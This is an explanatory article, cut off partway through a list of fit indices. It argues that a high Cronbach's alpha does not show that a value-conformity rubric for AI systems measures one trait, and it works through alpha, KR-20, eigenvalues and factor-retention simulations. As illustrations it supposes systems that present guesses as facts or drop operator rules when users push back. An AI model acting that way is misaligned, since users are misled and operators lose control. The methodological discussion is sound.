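# Why a high Cronbach's alpha does not show that a value-conformity scale measures one trait

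## What alpha and a one-dimensional scale are

Cronbach's alpha is a statistic that researchers compute from the answers to a questionnaire, usually to show that its questions are consistent with one another. It mostly falls between 0 and 1. Psychologists report it for nearly every test they publish, and people who work on AI now use it too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, teaches it alongside other methods. A value-conformity scale is a set of questions, statements or rubric lines, called items, whose scores add up to a single number for how well an AI system's conduct matches stated values.

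An alpha of .88 does not show that the items measure one thing. Even if they did, the total might not measure value conformity.

Some researchers do treat a high alpha as evidence that a scale measures one trait. *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* quotes a study whose authors got alphas of .92, .90 and .92 for a questionnaire, the SEPS, in three surveys and took them as "indicating that the SEPS is measuring one construct". *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, an article on how psychologists build scales, cites a review that found alpha was often the only psychometric evidence authors gave.

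### A worked example

An invented scale has twelve items, six about honesty ("tells the user when it is unsure") and six about deference to instructions ("keeps to the operator's rules when a user pushes back"). A rater scores an AI system from 1 to 5 on each item, and the total score is the sum. Here are five systems' scores on four of the items, two about honesty (H1, H2) and two about deference (D1, D2).

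| System | H1 | H2 | D1 | D2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Every item has a mean of 3. An item's variance measures how widely the systems' scores spread around that mean. It is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of systems. For H1 the distances are 1, 1, 0, −1 and −1, so the squares add up to 4 and the variance is 4/4 = 1. The other three items also have a variance of 1, while the totals have a variance of 32/4 = 8.

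The extra spread comes from covariance, which measures whether two items go up and down together. Multiply the two distances for each system, add up the products and divide by 4 again. H1 and H2 have a covariance of .75, and so do D1 and D2. Between honesty and deference items the covariances are small, .25 for two of the pairs and zero for the other two. The variance of a total always equals the item variances plus every covariance counted twice, here 4 + 2 × 2 = 8. (A correlation is a covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1. These items all have a variance of 1, so the two coincide.)

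Alpha compares the item variances with the variance of the total. For k items,

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

which gives 4/3 × (1 − 4/8) = .67 for the table. If the items had nothing to do with each other, the covariances would be zero, the total's variance would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be 0. If all four items were copies of one item, the fraction would be 1/4, and multiplying by 4/3 brings the result up to exactly 1. Alpha can also go below zero, when the covariances are negative on average. Sijtsma (2009), in *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness*, notes that this sometimes happens because someone forgot to flip the scores of negatively worded items.

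Systems B, C and D all total 12. D scored 4s on deference and 2s on honesty, while B scored higher on honesty than on deference. Anyone who sees only the total would call all three equally conforming.

Suppose that, across a large batch of systems, each of the full twelve items has a variance of 1, two items on the same trait correlate .60, and an honesty item correlates .20 with a deference item. With each pair counted twice, the covariances add up to 60 × .60 + 72 × .20 = 50.4. Adding the twelve item variances gives the total score a variance of 62.4, so alpha is 12/11 × (1 − 12/62.4) = .88.

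A rubric may have pass/fail lines in place of a five-point scale. For yes/no items alpha takes a form that goes by the name KR-20, because it was the twentieth formula in a 1937 paper by Kuder and Richardson. If a share p of the systems passes an item and a share q = 1 − p fails it, the item's variance is p × q, so

KR-20 = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of p × q over the items / variance of the total)

If a 4 or 5 in the table counts as a pass, each item has p = .4 and p × q = .24, and the products sum to .96 across the items. The five systems pass 4, 1, 1, 2 and 0 items, so the variance of their totals is 1.84 (dividing by 5 this time, to match p × q), and KR-20 is .64.

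Researchers customarily treat an alpha of .70 as high enough. In *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, Cortina (1993) complained that authors report an alpha above .70 and move on without interpreting it, though how much reliability is adequate depends on the decision at hand. For example, the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam, is reliable enough to distinguish a 750 from a 450 but not from a 749. The four-item table falls just short of .70 and the twelve-item scale easily exceeds it, although both contain the same two traits.

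### Reliability, internal consistency, unidimensionality, validity

Writers often use these words as synonyms, and most of the trouble with alpha starts there.

Alpha is meant to estimate reliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) give the standard definition in *Part II*. A score X consists of a true score T, the average over endless independent repetitions of the same test, plus a random error E. Reliability is the share of the variance of X that belongs to T. It also equals the correlation between the test and a parallel test, which has the same true scores and the same variance. Researchers who have given a test only once cannot observe either quantity, so they use alpha. If the errors are random and unrelated to each other, alpha cannot exceed the reliability, and it equals the reliability only when the items' true scores differ by no more than a constant. These results hold for whole populations;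 an estimate from a sample can be too high or too low. A reliable measure can also be inaccurate, as in Stanford AIMS Lab's example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

Internal consistency is the vaguest of the four terms. Cortina uses it for the degree to which items are interrelated. Hattie, in *Methodology Review*, treats it as little more than a label for methods that use item variances and covariances from a single sitting, and doubts that the term is useful. However it is defined, internal consistency can differ from reliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt illustrate this with a deliberately nonsensical test that adds up shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. The three barely correlate, so alpha is about zero, but each would barely change if measured again, so reliability is close to 1.

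A scale is unidimensional if one unobserved variable, called a factor, explains all the correlations among its items. An item's loading is the strength of its relation to the factor. With a single factor and items of variance 1, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings. The six honesty items fit this pattern with loadings of .775 each, since every pair correlates at .60 and .775 × .775 = .60. Among systems that are equally honest, the factor is constant and the items are uncorrelated.

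Hattie states the general form. Items are unidimensional when there is a single variable θ such that, among respondents with the same θ, the answers to different items are statistically independent. A weaker version, which is the one researchers commonly test, asks only that the items be uncorrelated:

Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ | θ) = 0 for every pair of different items i and j

The two versions are equivalent when the scores are jointly normal. The word "single" is essential because items that depend on two traits also become independent once both traits are fixed, yet those items are not unidimensional.

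The twelve items together do not meet the definition of a one-dimensional scale. A single factor could produce the correlations of .60 within each trait only if every item had a loading of .775, but then honesty items would also correlate at .60 with deference items, and they correlate at only .20. The scale therefore has two dimensions and an alpha of .88, and its correlations are not unusual. A one-dimensional test can also have a low alpha. Sijtsma constructed a six-item test with exactly one factor and correlations of only .04 between items, and its alpha is .20.

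Validity concerns whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. The honesty items could be reliable and unidimensional and still measure how politely a system hedges. Hattie points out that finding a unidimensional set of items is a separate task from naming the dimension. *Delimiting coefficient alpha from internal consistency and unidimensionality* (2015) places unidimensionality and internal consistency, however defined, under validity, since both concern what a test measures, and leaves only alpha under reliability. It also gives examples of attributes that need not be unidimensional. Value conformity may well be such an attribute. A developer could have good reasons to want a sum of honesty and deference, but would then have no reason to claim that the sum measures one trait.

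### Where the coefficient came from

Others derived alpha before Cronbach. Until the 1950s, researchers usually estimated reliability by splitting a test into halves, correlating the two half-scores and correcting for the shorter length. According to Sijtsma and Pfadt, a test could be split in many ways (462 for twelve items split into equal halves), and researchers disagreed about which split and which correction were best. Kuder and Richardson had published the formula for yes/no items in 1937. Hoyt reached the same results through analysis of variance in 1941, and Guttman derived the general coefficient in 1945 as one of six lower bounds to reliability. In *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests*, Cronbach (1951) then showed that alpha is the mean of all the split-half coefficients, which removed the need to choose a split.

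That paper contains both a source of the misreading and a warning against it. In the abstract, Cronbach called alpha an appropriate index of "first-factor concentration" except in very short tests, which is easily taken to mean that alpha shows a test measures one thing. But he also advised dividing a test with distinct subtests before applying the formula. Dividing the invented scale this way would give an alpha of .90 for honesty and another of .90 for deference, instead of a single alpha of .88. Sijtsma suspects that the misreading survived partly because it is convenient to have one number for both reliability and what the items measure.

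Cronbach (1978) recalled choosing the name "alpha" to distinguish the paper from a "Coefficient Beta" and four other papers that never got written. In the same note, he described alpha as the "consistency of persons, over items, holding occasion fixed".

### Who the "persons" are

With AI systems, it is less obvious who the persons are. Alpha is calculated from a table of scores and describes variation between its rows, whatever they represent. Researchers fill such tables by having people rate an AI system, having a model answer questions about itself, or having a judge score a model's responses.

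When people rate an AI system, each row of the data is a person. If they all rate the same assistant, all the variation is among the raters. If A to E in the table were five people rating one assistant, alpha would still be .67, but it would reflect how people who rate the assistant high on H1 also tend to rate it high on H2. Alpha could be high just because some people like AI and others don't. The total score may then separate enthusiasts from sceptics very reliably, but it can't separate one assistant from another because the data include only one.

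When language models answer a questionnaire about themselves, the rows of data may be different models, or repeated runs of one model with a new prompt, persona or random seed each time. Alpha across fifty models depends on how the models differ, while alpha across fifty runs of one model depends on how sampling and wording change its answers. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that prompt format changes a model's responses even at temperature 0, the setting that minimises randomness in its output. A structure that appears across models need not appear across runs. Sijtsma cites similar work on people by Molenaar, in which a five-factor personality structure found across a group at one point in time did not match the structures of individuals who took the same inventory repeatedly.

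A judge is a language model that scores another model's output against a rubric. When a judge does the scoring, each row of the table is often a single response, though a researcher can also average a model's responses and use one row per model. With a thousand responses from one model, alpha describes how those responses differ, and some of the difference will come from easy and hard prompts. The same judge also gives every score in a row, so its habits affect the whole table. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that reliability analysis misses systematic bias, such as a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt.

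The choice of rows also determines how much the scores vary. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a benchmark can have a high overall alpha and still be unreliable for the strongest models once they pass nearly every item. The same would be true of the invented scale if the newest systems scored 5 on all twelve items. An alpha of .88 from a broader batch would not help rank them. Dimensionality depends on the rows too. Hattie calls it a joint property of the items and the sample of people who answer them. Honesty and deference might correlate weakly across systems from many developers and strongly across successive versions of one model. The same twelve items would then have two clear dimensions in the first dataset and close to one in the second.

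## Why several unrelated traits can still give a high alpha

Alpha depends on how many items a scale has and how strongly they correlate on average, so it doesn't reflect which items correlate with each other. Only the pattern of correlations could show whether the scale measures one trait or several.

### The formula in terms of correlations

Suppose every item has a variance of 1, as in the invented scale, and let r be the mean correlation between two different items. A scale of k items has k(k − 1) correlations if each pair counts twice, so the total has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r. The item variances sum to k. Putting both into the formula for alpha gives

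alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − k / (k + k(k − 1)r))

which simplifies to

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Psychologists call this standardised alpha. It equals ordinary alpha for the invented scale, but the two can differ when the items' variances differ, as in a rubric that mixes pass/fail lines with five-point lines. Cortina explains that standardised alpha is suitable when the total adds up standardised item scores, and ordinary alpha when it adds up raw scores. Popular software prints both, and *The Relationship Between Unstandardized and Standardized Alpha, True Reliability* warns against reporting whichever is larger, since they estimate the reliability of different totals.

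In the twelve-item scale (version B), items correlated .60 within each trait and .20 between honesty and deference. The mean correlation is 50.4/132 = .382, and the new formula again gives an alpha of .88.

In version A, honesty and deference are unrelated. Items on the same trait still correlate at .60, but every correlation between an honesty item and a deference item is zero. The correlations now add up to 60 × .60 = 36, so r is 36/132 = .273 and alpha is 12 × .273 / (1 + 11 × .273) = .82. This is well above the customary .70, even though the scale combines two unrelated traits.

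A twelve-item scale on which every pair of items correlates at .273 has the same alpha. That scale has a single factor, and each item loads .52 on it.

| Twelve-item scale | Correlation within each set of six | Correlation between the sets | Mean r | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: two unrelated traits | .60 | 0 | .273 | .82 |
| Version B: two related traits | .60 | .20 | .382 | .88 |
| One trait | .273 | .273 | .273 | .82 |

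Sijtsma compares three tests of twelve items each. The first has a single cluster of twelve items, the second has two clusters of six, and the third has three clusters of four, with no correlation between clusters. The covariances add up to the same amount in each test, so alpha is .770 for all three.

### Averaging over the splits

Cronbach proved that alpha is the mean of all the split-half coefficients, so we can see this effect by comparing the splits. His coefficient for a split is four times the covariance between the two half-scores, divided by the variance of the total score. It is high when strongly correlated items are in opposite halves and low when they are in the same half. Version A has a total variance of 48, and its 462 splits give only four different coefficients.

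| Honesty items in the two halves | Number of splits | Split-half coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 200 | .90 |
| 4 and 2 | 225 | .80 |
| 5 and 1 | 36 | .50 |
| 6 and 0 | 1 | 0 |

The mean coefficient across all 462 splits is .82. Only one split puts all the honesty items in one half and all the deference items in the other. Its coefficient is zero because the two traits are unrelated, but it is only one of the 462 coefficients in the mean.

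Reporting the mean correlation between items, r, instead of alpha would help a little. Cronbach recommended something close to this because alpha grows with the length of a test, even when the items are no more closely related. But Hattie cites a 1940 warning that a test can have a high mean correlation even though its most common correlation is zero. In version A, r is .273, and 36 of the 66 pairs of items do not correlate at all.

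Cortina suggested also looking at the spread of the correlations. Take two tests of four items. In the first, every pair correlates at .30. In the second, two pairs correlate at .70 and the remaining four at .10. Both tests have a mean correlation of .30 and an alpha of .63. Cortina divides the standard deviation of the correlations by the square root of k(k − 1)/2 − 1, where k is the number of items. This gives 0 for the first test, .13 for the second and .04 for Version A. Cortina regards a large value as a symptom of several dimensions, not proof of them. The value also shrinks as the number of items grows, so a reader who sees .04 next to an alpha of .82 may well think it negligible.

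### What happens at the pass mark

Suppose a developer releases any system that averages at least 3.5 across the twelve items. One candidate scores 5 on every honesty item and 2 on every deference item. It is candid with users but stops following the operator's rules when users push back. Another scores 2 on every honesty item and 5 on every deference item, so it follows the rules but presents guesses as facts. Both average 3.5, so both pass, and no other pass mark would separate them.

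Gaps that wide would be rare, but smaller ones would not. If the scores are roughly normal, average honesty and average deference would differ by a point or more in about 39% of systems in version A and about 30% in version B. On the one-trait scale, which has the same alpha as version A, the averages of the same two sets of six items would differ that much in only about 4% of systems, and those gaps would all be due to noise.

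Cortina accepts that a high alpha means the total contains little error from the particular choice of items, even when the items measure several traits. Such a total might even serve a practical purpose such as selecting applicants. But in Cortina's view nobody could interpret it, because nobody would know what the test was consistently measuring. This is a serious problem for a value-conformity scale, since a developer who learns that a system failed will want to know what to fix.

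### Published counterexamples

Green, Lissitz and Mulaik built the best-known counterexample in 1977. Hattie and Cortina both describe it. The test has ten items and five uncorrelated factors. Each item depends equally on two of the factors, and no two items depend on the same two, which is why there are ten items: five factors make ten pairs. The factors account for 90% of each item's variance, so the loadings are about .67. (Hattie and Cortina both print .45 as the loading, but .45 must be its square, because two of them have to add up to .90.)

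Two items correlate at .45 if they share a factor and at zero if they don't. Thirty of the 45 pairs share a factor, so the mean correlation is .30 and alpha is .81, even though no factor is common to all ten items.

According to Hattie, Green and colleagues also ran simulations and found that alpha rose with the number of items and with the number of factors that each item depended on. An index of unidimensionality should fall when each item depends on more factors. Green and colleagues concluded that alpha's main defect as such an index was its tendency to rise as a test gets longer.

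Cortina had two complaints about these simulations. They varied several things at once, and their tests had between 19 and 75 items, while many scales in applied research are shorter. Cortina therefore calculated alpha for tests of 6, 12 and 18 items with one, two or three unrelated dimensions. These are the results when items on the same dimension correlate at .50:

| Number of items | One dimension | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
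|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | .86 | .60 | .40 |
| 12 | .92 | .78 | .65 |
| 18 | .95 | .85 | .76 |

For a fixed number of items, alpha falls as dimensions are added. But to tell whether an alpha of .78 is low enough to suggest that twelve items measure more than one trait, a reader must know how strongly items on the same dimension correlate. A reader who knows that has already looked at the correlations and no longer needs alpha. Without that knowledge, an alpha of about .85 could come from six items on one trait or eighteen items on two unrelated traits.

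A long test can have a high alpha even if its items correlate only weakly. Cortina notes that with two unrelated dimensions and correlations of only .30 between the items within each, any test of more than 14 items reaches an alpha of .70. In practice the dimensions of a scale usually correlate somewhat, as in version B, which raises alpha further.

In a real-data example from Sijtsma's paper, 828 people who lived near a foul-smelling factory answered eight items about how they coped with the odour. An analysis of the correlations suggested two sets of four items. Alpha was .736 for one set, .640 for the other and .778 for all eight together. Anyone who chose the version with the highest alpha would have combined two sets that the analysis had separated.

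Schmitt, in *Uses and Abuses of Coefficient Alpha* (1996), also showed that alpha does not measure unidimensionality, and warned that researchers who use it that way may seriously misread their measures. Hau (1995), in *Reliability and Dimensionality*, addressed researchers in Hong Kong who assumed that alpha corresponds one-to-one with the number of dimensions. In Hau's simulated data, some scales with a high alpha had several dimensions, and a low alpha did not imply more than one.

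### One trait with a low alpha

If four items all correlate with each other at .15, one factor with loadings of .39 explains every correlation, so the items are unidimensional. But alpha is only 4 × .15 / (1 + 3 × .15) = .41, and most reviewers would reject the scale.

Adding ten more items of the same kind raises alpha to .71, just over the usual threshold. The longer scale measures the trait better because more of the noise averages out, but it is no more one-dimensional than the shorter one, since both have a single factor.

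This complicates a claim that many textbooks and articles repeat. Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, a guide for medical educators, write that internal consistency is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for unidimensionality. Version A shows that it is not sufficient. Whether it is necessary depends on what internal consistency means. If it means that the items correlate with each other at all, the four items easily meet the condition, and so does almost any scale. If it means a high alpha, as a reader of the guide could easily assume, then it is not necessary, because the four items measure one trait without a high alpha.

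Tavakol and Dennick go further and, citing Cortina, recommend using alpha to confirm that a set of items has a single dimension. Cortina's narrower advice was to first establish by other means that there is a single factor, then use alpha to measure how strong it is. Cortina also called this second step confirming unidimensionality, reasoning that an analysis might find one factor among items that correlate at only .10. But those items could still have exactly one factor, though a weak one. Sijtsma's one-factor test with an alpha of .20 belongs to a series of seven tests that all have one factor. At the other end of the series, the items correlate at .60 and alpha is .90.

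Researchers who treat a high alpha as necessary can damage a scale when they revise it. To raise a low alpha, Tavakol and Dennick suggest deleting items that barely correlate with the total score. Suppose the invented scale had nine honesty items and three deference items, with the correlations of version A. Alpha would be .87. Each deference item would correlate at only .16 with the sum of the other eleven items, compared with .69 for each honesty item, so the deference items would look bad. Deleting them one at a time would raise alpha to .88, then .90, then .93. The nine remaining items would measure honesty very well but not deference, and the scale might still be called a measure of value conformity.

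Tavakol and Dennick also say that a test measuring several concepts should have a separate alpha for each, which would prevent this. But the advice only helps someone who already knows the test measures several concepts.

### Alpha as a lower bound

None of these examples shows that alpha is a bad estimate of reliability. Its defenders have a good argument that it isn't, and part of that argument has been proved mathematically.

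The proof that alpha cannot exceed the reliability when errors are unrelated, which Sijtsma credits to Guttman, is short. Write Tᵢ for the true score on item i. The difference between two true scores cannot have a negative variance, so

Var(Tᵢ) + Var(Tⱼ) ≥ 2 Cov(Tᵢ, Tⱼ)

Summing this inequality over all pairs of items makes the left side (k − 1) times the sum of the true-score variances, because each item belongs to k − 1 pairs. The right side becomes C, the sum of all the covariances with each pair counted twice. C is the same for observed scores as for true scores because the errors are unrelated. The true-score variances therefore add up to at least C/(k − 1).

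The true part of the total score has a variance equal to those variances plus C, which makes it at least C × k/(k − 1). Dividing by V, the variance of the observed total, gives

reliability ≥ k/(k − 1) × C/V

and the right side is alpha. Factors do not come into the argument anywhere. The items could measure one trait or twelve.

For version A, the bound is correct but rather loose. If all the variance an item does not share with the other five in its set is random error, then 40% of each item's variance is error. The total error variance is 4.8 out of 48, so the reliability is .90, while alpha is .82. Under the same assumption, the reliability of the one-trait scale equals its alpha of .82. The scale that mixes two unrelated traits is therefore more reliable than the one-trait scale, even though both have the same alpha.

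Sijtsma found this pattern with three six-item tests, all with an alpha of .533. For each test, Sijtsma computed the greatest lower bound, which is the smallest reliability compatible with the covariances. The bound was .533 for the test with one cluster of items, .667 for the test with two and .889 for the test with three. Sijtsma concludes that researchers should prefer this bound to alpha, though it can be much too high in samples of fewer than about 1,000 people. Revelle and Zinbarg (2009), in *Coefficients Alpha, Beta, Omega, and the GLB*, recommend a coefficient called omega total instead, but they agree with Sijtsma that alpha is the wrong statistic for judging how well a test measures one concept.

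Schmitt points out that underestimating reliability can lead researchers to overestimate a correlation. Random error weakens the correlation between two measures, and researchers often correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability. Suppose the total score on version A correlates at .60 with an expert panel's verdict and, for simplicity, that the verdict contains no error. Using the reliability of .90 gives a corrected correlation of .63, while using alpha gives .66. Because alpha underestimates the reliability of a multidimensional scale, the correction makes the scale look closer to the experts than it is.

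The theorem also relies on the assumption that the items' errors are uncorrelated. If a judge happens to be lenient on one response and raises all twelve scores together, the errors are correlated, so part of C is error and alpha can exceed the reliability.

### Items as a sample from a domain

Cronbach did not much like the lower-bound interpretation because it counts everything stable about an item, including any quirk of its wording, as part of what the test measures. He thought this was of little use to testers, who care about a particular twelve questions only as a sample. If there were not "plenty more where these came from", a score would not represent anything more significant than itself.

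On this view, anything specific to one item is error, since a new sample of items would not contain it. Cronbach showed that alpha then estimates the correlation between two tests whose items are drawn at random from a pool of items like those in the original test. Alpha is not a lower bound on that correlation.

In version A, an alpha of .82 means that two random draws of twelve items would have totals that correlate at about .82. The number of honesty items would vary between draws (one might have eight and another four), and this lowers the correlation. If a developer always chose six honesty items and six of the other kind, two such tests would correlate at .90. Cronbach expected planned tests to agree better than random ones for this reason, though he thought the difference was usually small.

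Robitzsch (2023), in *To Check or Not to Check?*, relies on this view to defend alpha against ConPsy, a checklist for assessing questionnaires. ConPsy states that alpha assumes unidimensionality and equal loadings. Robitzsch argues that alpha instead requires the items to be exchangeable and representative of their domain, which concerns how researchers chose them. Equal loadings are necessary only if one defines reliability through a factor model, in which the items are fixed. If the items are a random sample, no such model is necessary, and Robitzsch thinks nobody should blame researchers for using alpha on that basis.

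The argument is good, and it corrects some of alpha's critics, who write as though the coefficient were meaningless for a scale with two traits. An alpha of .82 for version A is meaningful because it estimates how strongly total scores would correlate with totals from a different set of items.

But this defence also limits what we can learn from alpha about dimensions. Because the calculation does not assume a single factor, it gives a valid result whether there is one factor or two, and the result can be the same in both cases. Robitzsch accepts that a larger alpha does not automatically mean a more unidimensional scale.

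Robitzsch also doesn't think scales should be unidimensional. When a scale has several facets and some are more reliable than others, a change that raises reliability can lower validity. In the nine-and-three scale, for example, deleting the deference items raised alpha from .87 to .93 but removed a quarter of what the scale was meant to cover.

Under this defence, developers still have to say which domain the items represent, and Robitzsch mentions interviews with experts as one way to support such a claim. For value conformity, they have to decide how much of the domain is honesty and how much is deference. A pool with equal numbers of each and a pool with three honesty items for every deference item would rank systems differently, and both could yield a high alpha. Even with the proportions settled, a second test with six new items on each trait would tend to give about the same total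 to the candid system that drops the rules and the obedient one that bluffs.

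## Testing the number of dimensions with factor analysis

Alpha depends on the average correlation between items. Factor analysis uses each correlation separately, so it can distinguish scales that have the same alpha. In exploratory factor analysis, researchers use the data to estimate how many factors there are and which items go with each. In confirmatory factor analysis, they specify both beforehand and check how well their model reproduces the correlations.

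### An exploratory analysis of version B

Factor analysis starts from a table of the correlations between items. For version B, the table has twelve rows and twelve columns. The entries are 1 on the diagonal, .60 for two items on the same trait, and .20 for an honesty item and a deference item.

Researchers then compute the table's eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the variance of a weighted sum of the item scores, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The first eigenvalue is the largest variance that any such sum can have. The second is the largest variance of a sum that does not correlate with the first sum, and so on. Twelve items with a variance of 1 have twelve eigenvalues, which always add up to 12.

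In version B, each item correlates at .60 with five others and at .20 with the remaining six. The weighted sum with the largest variance gives every item the same weight, and its variance, the first eigenvalue, is 1 + 5 × .60 + 6 × .20 = 5.2. The next sum contrasts the two traits by giving deference items a negative weight, so the second eigenvalue is 1 + 5 × .60 − 6 × .20 = 2.8. The other ten eigenvalues are all 1 − .60 = .4.

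When the first sum weights all items equally, the variance of the total score is 12 times the first eigenvalue. Alpha then depends only on the first eigenvalue, so two such scales with the same first eigenvalue have the same alpha even if their second eigenvalues differ.

| Twelve-item scale | Alpha | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: two unrelated traits | .82 | 4.0 | 4.0 | .40 |
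| Version B: two related traits | .88 | 5.2 | 2.8 | .40 |
| One trait | .82 | 4.0 | .73 | .73 |

These eigenvalues still include variance specific to single items. To remove it, researchers replace each 1 on the diagonal with an estimate of the item's communality, the share of its variance that comes from the common factors. In version B that share is .60. The first two eigenvalues fall to 4.8 and 2.4 and the rest fall to zero, so two factors explain all the correlations.

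The last step is to find the loadings. At first, every item loads .63 on one factor. On the other, honesty items load .45 and deference items −.45. Researchers can then rotate the factors, replacing them with different combinations that reproduce the correlations equally well. A rotation that allows the factors to correlate gives each honesty item a loading of .775 on one factor and zero on the other, and does the reverse for deference items. The two rotated factors correlate at .33. Because both solutions fit equally well, the initial loadings alone do not justify labeling the first factor "value conformity" and ignoring the second.

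Both sets of loadings fit version B perfectly, so the data give no reason to prefer either. Researchers usually report the rotated loadings because they are easier to interpret when each item belongs to one factor. Some prefer a bifactor model, which includes a factor common to all the items as well as narrower ones.

### How many factors to keep

In real data the small eigenvalues are never all equal, because sampling error raises some and lowers others. Researchers therefore need a rule for deciding which eigenvalues represent factors.

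The Kaiser rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a factor should explain at least as much variance as a single item. For version B, it keeps two factors. But sampling error alone can raise an eigenvalue above 1, so the rule tends to keep too many.

A scree plot shows the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, and the researcher looks for the bend where they stop falling steeply. In version B the bend comes after the second eigenvalue. Real plots are often ambiguous, so some researchers replace the visual judgement with a calculation. Chien (2012), in *Cronbach's Alpha with the Dimension Coefficient to Jointly Assess a Scale's Quality*, divides the first eigenvalue by the second and the second by the third, then divides the first result by the second to get R. The coefficient is R/(1 + R), and a value above .67 suggests one dimension. Version B gets .21 and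 the one-trait scale gets .85. In 720 simulated datasets, this coefficient separated scales with one dimension from the others much better than alpha did. However, Chien used parallel analysis to decide which scales had one dimension, so the result shows only that the coefficient agrees with that method.

Parallel analysis, which Horn introduced in 1965, compares the eigenvalues with those from random data. The researcher generates many random datasets with as many rows and items as the real one, and keeps a factor if its eigenvalue exceeds the average (or the 95th percentile) of the random eigenvalues in the same position. With 200 systems and twelve unrelated items, the first two random eigenvalues are around 1.4 and 1.3. Version B's first two eigenvalues, 5.2 and 2.8, are much higher.

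Researchers sometimes have to use judgement even with parallel analysis. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applied it to language models' benchmark scores and kept five factors, although in one version of the data a sixth eigenvalue was slightly above its counterpart from random data.

Exploratory graph analysis (Golino and Epskamp, 2017) treats the items as a network. It links two items if they still correlate after the researcher controls for all the others. It drops weak links, then looks for clusters and counts each one as a dimension. In version B, these partial correlations are .17 between items for the same trait and less than .01 between items for different traits, so the two clusters are obvious.

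All four rules give two factors for version B, but they give different answers as the traits become more closely related. If honesty and deference items correlated at .50 instead of .20, the first two eigenvalues would be 7.0 and 1.0, so the Kaiser rule and parallel analysis would both keep one factor. But the partial correlations would be .15 within traits and .03 between them, so the network would still have two visible clusters.

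More generally, *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) describes how a very strong factor can "shadow" weaker ones, so that parallel analysis misses them. Items that all share one strong influence may therefore share others that the method does not detect.

### How often the rules are right

Researchers test the rules on simulated data, where they know the true number of factors. Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper (2021), in *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, simulated 20 items with three factors. They varied the sample size (100 or 1,000), the correlation between factors (0 or .5) and the communalities, and drew 1,000 samples for each of the eight combinations. With high communalities, the items' loadings were roughly .77 to .89; with low ones, .45 to .63. Here is how often four of the rules gave the right answer with samples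 of 1,000, according to a statistical model that they fitted to the results:

| Rule | Strong items, unrelated factors | Strong items, related factors | Weak items, unrelated factors | Weak items, related factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser rule | 11% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Scree plot (automated) | 84% | 2% | 22% | 0% |
| Parallel analysis (95th percentile) | 92% | 95% | 3% | 5% |
| Exploratory graph analysis | 99% | 99% | 67% | 64% |

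The Kaiser rule did badly everywhere, yet Cosemans and colleagues cite a review in which 55% of studies still used it. Another simulation, *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches*, found that the rule gave too many factors when the researchers left 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix and tended to give too few when they used communalities instead.

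Parallel analysis was very accurate when items were strong, and version B's loadings of .775 are at the lower end of the range for strong items. When items were weak, even exploratory graph analysis needed a large sample, and it was only 30 to 33% accurate with samples of 100.

Five-point items are closer to what most value-conformity scales use. Markos and Tsigilis (2024), in *Dimensionality assessment in ordinal data*, simulated items with four or five response options and one, two or four factors. They tested 2,616 combinations of conditions, with samples of 300 to 1,000 and 100 datasets for each. Exploratory graph analysis found the right number of factors 71.0% of the time and parallel analysis 54.5%. Parallel analysis gave too few factors in 44.8% of cases and too many in only 0.7%.

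Parallel analysis performs worst on data like those a value-conformity scale could plausibly produce. With two factors that correlated at .6, five weak items on each and a sample of 300, it correctly found two factors only 6% of the time, compared with 71% for exploratory graph analysis. A single-factor result from parallel analysis is therefore weak evidence that such a scale measures one trait.

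Exploratory graph analysis can make the opposite mistake. When ten weak items measured one factor, it found a single dimension in only 41% of samples of 300, while parallel analysis did so in 99%. It is therefore sensible to run both. If they disagree, the strength of the items and the likely correlation between traits help decide which result to believe.

The two simulation studies disagree about how parallel analysis errs. Cosemans and colleagues found that it gave about two or three factors too many when the items were weak, while Markos and Tsigilis found that it usually gave too few. This is probably because Cosemans and colleagues added 200 minor influences to each dataset to imitate the untidiness of real data, and parallel analysis counted some of them as factors. Real rubrics surely contain minor influences too, such as two items that share a phrase, so parallel analysis could give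 too many factors for them as well as too few.

### Fitting one factor and then two

A confirmatory analysis starts with a hypothesis about which items load on which factors, often taken from an exploratory analysis. *Graph-Guided Bayesian Factor Analysis* (2026), for example, compares its method with a sequence in which parallel analysis sets the number of factors, an exploratory analysis estimates the loadings, and a confirmatory model keeps only loadings of at least .30. A good fit is weaker evidence for a structure when researchers find and test the structure on the same data, so a second batch of systems would give a fairer test.

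For version B, the natural comparison is between a one-factor model and a model with two correlated factors. The one-factor model is the two-factor model with the correlation between the factors fixed at 1.

Suppose we fit a single factor by least squares, which minimizes the squared differences between the actual and predicted correlations. Every item gets a loading of .62, so the model predicts that every pair will correlate at .62 × .62 = .38. The actual correlations are .60 within each trait and .20 between traits, which leaves residuals of about +.22 and −.18. A researcher who looked at these residuals would see which items belong together.

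Fit indices condense the residuals into one number:

- SRMR, the standardised root mean square residual, is roughly the typical size of a residual correlation. It is the square root of the mean squared residual, counting the diagonal. For the one-factor model above, it is .18.
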